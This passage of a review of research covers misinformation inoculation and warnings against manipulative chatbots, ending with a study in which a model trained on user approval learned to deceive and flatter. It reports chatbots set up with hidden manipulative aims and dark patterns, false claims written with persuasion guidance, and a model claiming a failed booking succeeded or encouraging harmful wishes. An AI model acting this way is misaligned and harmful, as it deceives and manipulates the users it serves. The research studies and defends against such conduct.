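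The harm from course B depends on how many of the claims she sees are false. Suppose 10 in 100 are. Before training she makes 23 mistakes, rejecting 18 true claims and accepting 5 false ones. She makes 21 after course A and 39 after course B. Course B would reduce her mistakes only if more than half of the claims were false, as in an inbox full of scams. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) point out in *Re-examining the bad news game* that most people come across more true news than false.

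Experimenters usually collect ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. They can then treat each point on the scale as a threshold, plot H against F at each threshold, and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The reader in the example would score about 72% before training, 83% after course A and 71% after course B.

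### A second look at the games

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) applied this method to five published studies of inoculation games, four on Bad News and one on Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. Some of the original articles said little about real news. For example, Basol and colleagues reported only ratings of fake posts when they compared Bad News with Tetris, although their participants had also rated real posts.

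The table shows three of the studies. A rise in the last column means that people became more doubtful.

| Study and group | AUC, before and after | Response bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First Bad News study (2019), players | 88%, 91% | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News and Tetris (2020), Bad News players | 73%, 75% | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Bad News and Tetris (2020), Tetris players | 70%, 71% | 0.03, 0.07 |
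| Go Viral! and Tetris (2021), Go Viral! players | 86%, 89% | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Go Viral! and Tetris (2021), Tetris players | 84%, 86% | 0.08, 0.11 |

In nearly every study, players became clearly more doubtful, but their ability to tell true from false hardly changed. The 2019 study found a statistically significant improvement, but it used two real tweets, and both reported things that most players already knew. In the Go Viral! study, people who played Tetris improved almost as much as those who played the inoculation game, perhaps because the later items were easier.

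Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games don't improve people's ability to tell true from false information and may be counterproductive. They argue that disbelieving the truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood. For example, someone who rejects sound evidence about COVID-19 vaccines may refuse vaccination, which they consider worse than vandalising phone masts in the belief that 5G causes the disease.

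Their conclusion is slightly stronger than their figures support. Of the eight results they report for players of the two games, the AUC rose in seven and stayed level in one, with an average gain of two percentage points. The five comparison groups barely changed on average. Most of the gains could individually be due to chance, but they are consistent enough that there may be a small real benefit.

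### Why a larger analysis disagreed

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable information without making them more doubtful in general. The team includes Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, two leading proponents of inoculation.

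Sample size explains part of the disagreement. A two-point gain is easy to miss among a hundred players but much easier to detect among tens of thousands. The two sides may therefore disagree less about the size of the benefit than about whether it matters. Seabrooke and colleagues argue that very large samples can make trivial effects statistically significant, and cite a study of Swedish school pupils in which Bad News improved discrimination by a Cohen's d of only 0.06.

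Results also depend on the range of lessons studied. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies of many kinds of inoculation. Belief in misinformation fell (d = 0.36) and belief in real information rose (d = 0.20), but there was no detectable drop in people's willingness to share misinformation. Seabrooke and colleagues reply that in the studies this analysis shares with the other 2023 analysis, inoculation mostly lowered ratings of real news.

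Neither point explains why Simchon and colleagues found no increase in doubt even for the games. They compared trained participants with untrained ones, while the earlier reanalysis mainly compared people before and after a game, and people may rate news differently the second time even without training. But the Tetris players in the table became only slightly more doubtful, so the method of comparison probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

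Stafford is more worried about where the data came from, because the same extended research group ran all 33 experiments. A shared flaw, such as fake items that were unrealistically easy to spot, could make them all wrong in the same way. He still became more inclined to think that inoculation works. He also cites an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024), in which people became more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false. But that study is better evidence about fact-checks and media-literacy tips, which also increased scepticism, than about inoculation games.

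One of the largest improvements from Bad News (d = 0.45) came from a study of 1,002 people in India, but everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. The AUC was 73% before the game and 72% after it. However, people who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either, so an easier second set can't fully explain the earlier result. Each test contained only two true headlines, and the sample was too small to detect a gain of a couple of points.

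Some newer lessons have done better. Across three randomised trials with 2,326 people, the game *Bad Vaxx* made players better at telling vaccine misinformation from other content, according to *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (2025). A version in which players fought misinformation worked better than one in which they spread it. *Bad News* only lets players spread misinformation, and Seabrooke and colleagues suspect that it teaches too little about recognising true news.

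Average bias can also hide changes that cancel out. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) therefore separate a third factor in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*: myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views and reject those that don't. If a course makes readers more suspicious of their opponents and more trusting of their own side, their overall readiness to believe may stay the same, and an analysis that pools all claims would miss both changes.

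### When spotting a trick isn't enough

Experiments also differ in what counts as a right answer. In the inoculation video experiments, viewers who had learned to distrust emotional language scored better by distrusting the emotional version of a post. But a story's tone doesn't reliably show whether it is true. For example, a headline about a mother's anguish over a closing hospital ward may be manipulative but accurate.

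Gordon Pennycook and colleagues ran five studies with 7,286 people. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but helped them tell true from false only when they also got an accuracy prompt, a reminder to consider whether a claim is true. The prompt alone didn't help them tell true from false.

One plausible explanation is that the lesson teaches people to notice how a headline is written to affect them, while the prompt directs their attention back to whether it is true. Without the prompt, people may treat emotional wording as evidence of falsehood, and so reject some emotional headlines that are true as well as some that are false.

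*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a trial with a more modest targeted benefit. An inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements against climate action (effect size 0.11), but did not noticeably change how they judged true statements or false statements in favour of action. The analysis was exploratory, but this is the pattern one would hope to see if the lesson sharpened judgement.

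### A lesson drawn from 214,646 claims

Most lessons teach techniques that researchers chose themselves. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, instead looked for the strategies that appear most often in 214,646 claims, in 51 languages, that 236 fact-checking organisations reviewed between January 2019 and April 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed up to five persuasion tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted the resulting 28,000 or so labels into 48 strategies and then into 13 groups. Six of the groups correspond to principles in Cialdini's catalogue, such as authority and social proof. The others cover emotional appeals and ways of hiding, distorting or inventing information.

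Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. Distorted information was much more common than fabricated information. Conspiracy theories, appeals to fear and fabricated information appeared together more often than expected by chance in all 15 of the languages with the most claims.

These figures show what misinformation often contains, but not how to recognise it. Fact-checkers had rated only 4% of the claims true, and the researchers didn't measure how often ordinary accurate news uses the same strategies. Accurate news also quotes experts, and if it did so 65% of the time, an appeal to authority wouldn't help a reader judge whether a claim was true.

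Guo and colleagues therefore combined the lesson with a reminder that a persuasion strategy doesn't make a claim false. In July 2026 they randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups. Two groups learned the strategies. They read how common each one was and which ones tended to occur together, then practised on three claims. Everyone rated 20 claims for believability from 1 to 7. Seven were true, and the other 13 were false claims written by GPT-4o. All of them were about events after October 2023, such as a bridge collapse in Baltimore.

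| What people received | Average rating of true claims | Average rating of false claims | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 | 76% |
| Reminder only | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 | 76% |
| Accuracy prompt | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 78% |
| Strategies only | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 | 79% |
| Strategies and reminder | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 | 80% |

The main result was not significant. Compared with no lesson, the full lesson widened the gap between true and false claims by 0.23 points (95% CI −0.12 to 0.58; d = 0.15). The improvement in AUC was only just significant, and only after the researchers excluded three people who had entered through a leaked link. The paper's title therefore claims more than the experiment established for people in general.

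The lesson did seem to help with unfamiliar subjects. On claims about topics participants said they had known little about, it widened the gap by 0.42 points (0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and the lesson's effect depended significantly on familiarity. People may rely more on how a claim is presented when they don't know the facts. Help with unfamiliar subjects would be useful with chatbots, since people often ask them about things they don't know. But participants rated their familiarity after the lesson, so the lesson could have influenced those ratings.

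The evidence that the lesson didn't spread doubt is stronger. Average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than about 0.2 in Cohen's d. Any benefit came from lower belief in false claims. On unfamiliar topics, belief in true claims may have risen slightly, but the estimate was imprecise.

People given the full lesson also took longer to finish the session, a median of 33 minutes against 26 for those given nothing. About 15% of those assigned to learn the strategies dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so those who stayed may have been unusually patient. Guo and colleagues calculated that the uneven dropout alone couldn't turn the estimated benefit into a harm, but the extra time spent thinking about misinformation may have contributed to the benefit.

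Language models responded far more strongly than people did. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, play the parts of 50 survey respondents. The full lesson raised its gap from 0.77 to 2.06 points, more than five times the gain in people. Results from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed why the reminder might matter. For claims it reported having no facts about, learning the strategies without the reminder narrowed its gap from 0.88 to 0.44, because its belief ratings for true claims fell. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96. People who learned the strategies without the reminder showed no such loss of belief in true claims, which is a reason not to treat simulated people as a substitute for real ones.

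### The same knowledge in an attacker's hands

Knowing which strategies misinformation uses could also help someone produce it. To test this, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims about 20 events, some without guidance and others with increasing amounts of information about the strategies. The most detailed guidance included which strategies tended to appear together. The researchers thought it inappropriate to show real participants so much deliberately persuasive falsehood, so they again used a language model to simulate people, this time a panel of 100 who rated the claims.

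Guidance raised the claims' average believability from 2.68 to 2.94 on the seven-point scale. Fact-checked claims that had really circulated about the same events scored higher, at 3.13. When the simulated readers received the full lesson, their ratings of all the claims fell by an average of 0.60 points. Claims written with the most effective guidance were then less believable than unguided claims had been without any lesson.

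This apparent success came from a test that favoured the defence in two ways. The attacker and the readers learned from the same list, and the attacker didn't know what the readers had learned. A cleverer attacker would avoid the strategies that trained readers look for. The simulated readers may also have responded to the lesson much more than real people would, as they did in the other experiment. Because every claim was false, the test couldn't distinguish better judgement from indiscriminate doubt. The researchers have kept the lesson and the attack instructions private and will consider requests for them case by case.

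### How quickly a lesson fades

Training is of little use if its effects fade before someone meets a manipulative message. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) used five experiments with 11,759 people to test how long inoculation lasts.

In the first, 1,825 people estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Some then read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. Among people who had not read an inoculation text, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among those who had just read one, the estimate rose from 85% to 92% despite the petition. Other participants read the petition only after a delay of days or weeks.

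The second experiment used Bad News and measured how reliable 674 people found misleading posts. Some participants in each experiment also had a booster after 8 or 9 days, either rereading the same text or playing a new version of the game. The table shows the effects in Cohen's d compared with people who had no lesson, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

| When researchers tested people | Climate text | Bad News |
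|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.90) | 0.78 (0.54 to 1.02) |
| After 8 or 9 days | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.56) | 0.24 (−0.01 to 0.50) |
| After 29 days | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.47) | No significant effect |
| After 29 days, with a booster | 0.48 (0.29 to 0.66) | No significant effect |

The text lost about half its effect within eight days, then faded more slowly. The game's effect seemed to fade faster, and the booster did not detectably help. In the remaining three experiments, which used a video about emotional language, the effect could still last a month. The formats aren't strictly comparable, because the text prepared people for one specific piece of misinformation while the game taught six general techniques. Remembering a particular fact about climate scientists may be easier than applying a general technique to new posts.

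The booster results for the text are encouraging but uncertain. People who read it twice did better than those who never read it, but not significantly better than those who read it once. Some of the apparent benefit may come from timing, because people who read it twice last saw it three weeks before the final test rather than four.

Maertens and colleagues found that people's memory of the lesson was a better predictor of how long it worked than their motivation to resist misinformation. The second reading substantially improved their memory of the text (d = 0.74) but didn't change their motivation. Motivation, which is central to McGuire's theory, may still matter for learning the lesson initially, but reminding people of its content may do more to preserve it than warning them again about the danger.

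The results for the game cover only ratings of misleading posts, so they can't show whether the fading effect was better judgement or general doubt. If people had mainly become more suspicious, losing the effect after a month might be a good thing.

### From headlines to live conversation

Very little of this research has involved live conversation. The false claims in Guo and colleagues' experiment came from an AI, but participants read them one at a time and couldn't ask questions. A chatbot could also mix manipulation with a great deal of helpful advice, and general suspicion would then lead people to reject the helpful advice too.

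In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns at set points. Two of the five groups learned about these patterns beforehand. Neither was significantly less likely to follow the manipulative recommendations than people with no protection, who followed 72% of them. In every group, the typical participant flagged no manipulative replies. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

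The researchers believe this was the first controlled test of such defences in live conversations with an AI. People used the chatbot soon after the lesson, so the experiment did not test whether a lesson would help weeks later. The share of manipulative recommendations people followed is also not enough to tell good judgement from doubt, since a participant who ignored everything the chatbot suggested would have had a perfect score.

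## Whether warnings and interfaces work during a conversation

People have to remember a lesson until they need it, but a warning can appear just before or during a conversation. Three experiments from 2026 tested such help on people talking with a chatbot that was trying to steer them. Each found some benefit, but its size seems to depend on what the researchers measured and how well the chatbot hid its aim.

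### A warning before the conversation

The simplest kind of help is a paragraph to read before the conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans took part. Some participants discussed politics with a chatbot after reading a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may stress one side of an issue. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

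In the first study, 1,992 people talked about housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was the average of four ratings and a choice between two organisations that could receive $100. In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5. A third group in this study read the same warning plus a statement of which answer the model would argue for.

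The warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment (95% CI 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, the general warning reduced it by 3.2 points, which could be due to chance, and the version that named the direction of persuasion reduced it by 3.5. Naming the direction had no detectable additional effect, although with about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points. This may be because people discussing a topic like the death penalty with a chatbot can probably tell from its first reply which side it is arguing.

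Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand report that warnings cut belief change by 48% (37% to 60%) and by 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4). People without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average, so a cut of 2.1 points would be only 25%. The percentages differ because the researchers calculated the 48% by finding the reduction separately for each topic and type of argument and then combining the results, so a topic can count for much more in one average than in the other. The 8.4 is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

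Any percentage reduction would be hard to interpret, because nobody had a neutral conversation for comparison. Extreme ratings tend to become more moderate the second time, as in the first study of Bad News. Here that drift looked like persuasion, because the model argued against people's initial answers unless their rating was near the middle of the scale. If drift accounted for 3 of the 8.4 points, the model had persuaded people by 5.4 points, and a reduction of 2.1 points would be nearly 40% instead of 25%.

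Drift of this kind makes the warning look less effective than it is. But the warning could also have reduced the drift, for example by prompting people to remember and repeat their first answer, which would make the warning look more effective than it is. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the before-and-after change is not a clean measure of persuasion. The comparison between people with and without a warning is sound, so the reduction of about 2 points is the safer figure.

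Trust in AI fell by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant (the interval ran from a drop of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7). The researchers take this as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion. But people could report the same general trust and still dismiss the next chatbot that told them something true. Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the experiments can't show how the warning would affect an honest conversation.

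### A label that names the author

Many legislators favour a simpler rule requiring labels on AI-written text, and the EU's AI Act includes such a requirement. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told one group that the author was an expert AI model and another that it was a human policy expert. A third group saw no label.

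Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The rise was 0.1 points larger with the AI label than with no label (−1.7 to 2.0), and 1.0 point smaller than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the small differences between labels. Only older participants were clearly less persuaded by a message with the AI label than by one with the human label.

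The word "expert" may have made the label an appeal to authority. The messages also relied on evidence and expert endorsement, and Gallegos and colleagues suspect that a label would matter more for an emotional or personal appeal. But the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label rather than a human one. Still, people can judge an argument weak and change their minds because of it.

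The authorship label had less effect than Orchinik and Rand's warning, perhaps because it gave readers no information about motive. The gap is only about 2 points, though, and both estimates have wide margins of error. In a live conversation, a label might even help the persuader, since people in Tomaino's experiments argued back less when they thought they were talking with an AI.

### Alerts at the moment of manipulation

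The *AI Watchdog* experiment tested alerts that appear during a conversation. An animated dog sat beside the chat window while a second language model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, checked every exchange for dark patterns. When it detected one, the dog barked, and the user saw the suspected category and a question about what the chatbot had just written. Some users could dismiss the alert, while others had to type an answer before continuing. Requiring an answer is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people pause, think or respond.

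The researchers included ten manipulative turns among the 28 that each participant saw, and every one led to a choice. Participants could also flag any reply they found suspicious. The table shows average results for groups of 30.

| Help | Manipulative recommendations followed | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% | 10.7% |
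| Alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert that required a written answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the alert that users could dismiss lowered compliance significantly compared with no help. Its result was 6 percentage points from the briefing's, and the groups were far too small to detect a difference of that size, so the experiment doesn't establish that the alert works better than a briefing. The small groups also mean there is no good evidence that having to write an answer made the alert worse. The results do count against the researchers' prediction that forced reflection would protect people best.

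Four in five participants flagged no replies. People who got alerts made different choices from those who didn't, but they didn't flag more replies, perhaps because they saw no need to report what an alert had already pointed out. But they also didn't report noticing more manipulation when the researchers asked afterwards. Alerts may therefore change what people do without teaching them to recognise manipulative tactics.

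Whether lower compliance was good for people depends on the recommendation. In one turn about a hypothetical trip to Paris, the chatbot praised one hotel as "a boutique gem" and described another in a single plain sentence. Participants could check on Google that the praised hotel had worse ratings and cost more. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the alerts.

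In other turns, the manipulation had little to do with the quality of the advice. For example, the chatbot complimented the user's taste before making one suggestion, or claimed to remember the smell of the bread at a place it recommended. A user who refused such a suggestion because of the manipulation might have missed something she would have enjoyed. The fall of 18 percentage points therefore combines harm avoided with good advice refused, in unknown proportions. The researchers also included choices after ordinary replies, but they don't report how people responded to those, which would have helped to separate the two.

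### Labels that explain the tactic and the aim

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports the largest effect of the three. In it, 488 people chose a topic from a short list, with options such as overwork or whether to trust companies with their data, and asked an AI adviser for advice. The adviser, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden and harmful aim, such as nudging people who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, at most one per reply, and had instructions to back off when the user resisted.

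About half of the participants had help from an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface interrupted them with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and identified the kind of pressure it had just used (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, small tags appeared under manipulative replies. Clicking a tag highlighted the relevant words and displayed the name of the tactic, how it might affect the reader and what aim it might serve. Users could also open a summary of the whole conversation, laid out like a nutrition label.

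People without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the belief the adviser was promoting, and people with them moved 3.3 points. The difference of 12 points (8 to 16) is large for this kind of research. The reported 78% reduction has the same weakness as Orchinik and Rand's percentage. The software offered people topics they had rated low, and low ratings tend to rise by themselves, which here meant moving in the adviser's direction. Some of the 15.3 points, and perhaps most of the 3.3, may therefore not be persuasion.

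Before each reply, the adviser wrote a private plan that named its tactic and aim, and DISARM displayed the plan's contents as labels. The experiment therefore tested labels based on information that ordinary users don't have. The researchers had first tried to detect tactics from the text of the replies alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model matched their labels hardly better than chance (0.01 to 0.11), so the researchers abandoned this approach.

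This severely limits how anyone could use DISARM. A company that wants to manipulate its customers won't hand over its chatbot's plans, and an honest company with access to those plans could stop the manipulative reply instead of labelling it. An independent tool would have to work from the text. AI Watchdog did this more successfully, probably because it looked for only five broad patterns, in fairly blatant examples that the researchers had scripted.

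With the labels, ratings of the adviser's intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7, and people were less inclined to act on its advice. They were right to be suspicious in this experiment, but it had no honest adviser, so it can't show how people would treat one. It also didn't test what happens when a label is wrong. People's distrust also extended to other systems. After the researchers had revealed the deception, people who had seen the labels agreed less than before that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind (from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 7). The other group learned of the same deception, but its ratings barely changed.

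### How people pushed back

The researchers categorized all 1,927 messages that people sent in the conversations that had labels. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some messages fit two categories.

| What the user did | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Went along with the adviser | 40.5% | Thanked it for a helpful suggestion |
| Disputed what it had claimed | 28.4% | Asked for citations |
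| Tried to change how it answered | 24.0% | Asked what the other options were |
| Expressed disbelief, unease or anger | 7.0% | Said they were not sure they believed it |
| Challenged its motives | 4.6% | Asked whether it was trying to manipulate them |

Even people who could read about the adviser's hidden aim disputed its claims six times as often as they questioned its motives. Those who agreed with the adviser more often also moved further towards its view (r = 0.28). This correlation doesn't prove that arguing back protected anyone, because people who were already unconvinced had more reason to argue.

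The table also can't show whether the labels made people argue more, because the researchers didn't sort messages from the group without labels, and their count includes messages people wrote before the first notice. Some people may have gone along politely but given the advice less weight. If so, an interface can protect people who dislike confrontation, as long as they don't feel obliged to follow the advice.

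### Making people stop and think

The idea of making people pause before accepting advice comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples. In the best-known test with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

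Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others faced one of three forms of cognitive forcing: they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. The final analysis covered 199 people.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
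| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing clearly made people less likely to copy a mistake, but people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference, so any gain on the wrong suggestions must have come with a small loss on the right ones. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. That gap could be chance, but it is the kind of loss that the 2026 experiments didn't report.

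Later results are mixed. In an experiment with 373 people by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), cited in *AI Watchdog*, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The review *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing made people rely more on automated advice, and describes "alert fatigue" among physicians.

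A pause can help only if people have something useful to think about. In the meal experiment, they could look at the picture again and form their own view. A user who has to type an answer to a barking dog learns nothing more about the hotel, and the typing may distract her from comparing prices. Five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, fit this account. In those studies, explanations of AI advice reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task without it.

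Changing the form of the advice may work better than slowing people down. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When it gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. A shopping assistant could list how two hotels differ and let the customer rank them, though a seller that wanted to promote one of them would have little reason to design it that way.

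### How warnings wear out

All three of the 2026 experiments lasted a single session, but people soon stop paying attention to warnings they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) cites a brain-imaging study in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, then declined further. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that people also became much less likely to heed warnings over three weeks. This decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

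Varying the design of Orchinik and Rand's warning might therefore help, since people would otherwise see the same words at the start of every chat. It wouldn't reduce false alarms. Measured against the script, the AI Watchdog tool raised an alert on about 4 of the 18 ordinary turns and missed about 1 of the 10 manipulative ones. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the ordinary turns, so most of those alerts were mistaken.

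In the experiment, about two alerts in three were correct, because more than a third of the turns were manipulative. If only 10 in every 1,000 replies were manipulative, a tool with the same error rates would catch about 9 of them and raise about 220 false alarms. Only about one alert in 25 would be correct, so users would have good reason to ignore the alerts.

Timing may also affect whether people pay attention to warnings. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which people often disregarded a warning that interrupted another task, but disregarded it much less when it came at a quieter moment. The DISARM team interviewed 12 people who tried an early version and found that the first notice sometimes appeared before people had finished reading the reply it referred to, so the team delayed it. They also removed a panel that listed every tactic throughout the conversation, because people found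 it overwhelming and rarely used it.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | When people got help | What it told them | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | With the message | An AI wrote it | About 10 points of belief change | No detectable difference |
| Orchinik and Rand | Before the conversation | Models can have instructions to persuade | 8.4 points of belief change | About 2 points less |
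| *AI Watchdog*, dismissible alert | After each suspicious reply | The suspected type of manipulation | 71.7% of recommendations followed | 53.7% followed |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | From the third reply onwards | The tactic, the words used and the hidden aim | 15.3 points of belief change | 3.3 points |

The last two columns measure different things, so a fall of 18 percentage points in compliance can't be ranked against a fall of 12 points in belief. Ratings may also exaggerate the protection, since someone who has just learned that a chatbot was manipulating her may not want to admit that it changed her mind. Choosing a hotel is closer to real behaviour than a rating is, but participants didn't have to pay for the room.

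The DISARM experiment also left more room for improvement, since its adviser moved people nearly twice as far as Orchinik and Rand's chatbots did. This was probably because participants felt less sure about their topic than most Americans do about the minimum wage.

Detail in a warning seems to matter most when the chatbot's aim is hard to see. In political debates, where the chatbot's direction was obvious, naming it had no detectable added effect. The DISARM interviews fit this explanation, because the first version of the adviser was so blatant that people saw through it and had little interest in the labels. The team then made it subtler. But the final interface combined a general warning, a tutorial, tags, explanations and a summary, so it is unclear which parts produced the effect. A plain notice that the chatbot could be manipulative might have achieved much of it.

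Warnings may also work better when people have something else to base their decision on. Users choosing between hotels could look up the ratings, and people asking about their working hours could return to their earlier views. Readers in the bookshop experiment had little else to base theirs on, which may be one reason the "Sponsored" label made little difference.

### What a field trial would need

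A realistic trial would give people an assistant for everyday decisions over two or three months. A few in every hundred of its recommendations would be manipulative, and the rest would be honest. Researchers would randomly assign people to get no help, a short general warning, alerts from a tool that works from the text alone and makes its usual mistakes, or alerts at random moments. The random alerts would test whether any interruption makes people more careful, whatever it says. Comparing the first week with the last would show how much of the benefit remains once people are used to the warnings and alerts.

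To measure how much good advice people wrongly refuse, the researchers need decisions whose value they can calculate, such as a choice between phone contracts. Suppose alerts reduce how often people follow manipulative recommendations from 60% to 40%, and honest ones from 80% to 75%. Following a manipulative recommendation costs £40, and refusing an honest one costs £5. The table shows the results for 100 recommendations.

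| Manipulative recommendations per 100 | Losses avoided | Good advice lost | Net effect of the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £80 | £22.50 | £57.50 saved |
| 5 | £40 | £23.75 | £16.25 saved |
| 1 | £8 | £24.75 | £16.75 lost |

The same tool would help customers of a dishonest shop but harm customers of an honest one. A trial that included only manipulative advice, as the DISARM experiment did, would not detect that harm.

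The researchers would have to limit the harm, for example by keeping the stakes small and refunding losses. They would also need to protect privacy, because an alert tool reads every conversation. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the manipulative recommendations (r = 0.22), so the records of such a tool could help a company find its most persuadable customers. AI Watchdog's designers want future versions to run on the user's own device, but their prototype sent conversations to a server.

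People in the trial should be free to leave a conversation, change assistants or turn the alerts off. Participants in the DISARM experiment had to send at least seven messages, even if they had stopped trusting the adviser after three. At home they could have left the conversation, which may be the best response to a manipulative chatbot. The trial should also record how often people leave conversations with honest chatbots.

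## How feedback can weaken or strengthen resistance

A shopper who takes bad advice from a chatbot can learn from the mistake only if she finds out the advice was bad. The company that runs the chatbot often learns more from the conversation, because it can see whether she bought anything, came back the next day or pressed the thumbs-up button. This kind of feedback can make a chatbot better at manipulating people, though other kinds can help people resist.

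### How users' approval can reward manipulation

A company can train a model on its users' ratings. The model's replies to similar questions vary a little, and some users rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely. The adjusted model goes back to users, and the cycle repeats.

Nothing in this cycle checks whether a reply was true or helped the user. Suppose people show a chatbot their business plans, and it sometimes points out that a plan has no customers and sometimes calls the plan bold. If people approve of the praise more often, the chatbot will give more of it after each round of training.

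Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran this cycle on Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used other language models to simulate the users and generate the ratings because testing on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
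|---|---|---|
| A user longs to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Advice that led the user to try it and enjoy it | Leave out the drawbacks |
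| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, and larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family learned them too. But the researchers had designed these users to reward harmful replies. The experiment shows that models can learn such replies when users reward them, but it doesn't measure how many real users do. Williams and colleagues accept that the third situation, in which the risky choice turned out to be pleasant, was unrealistic.

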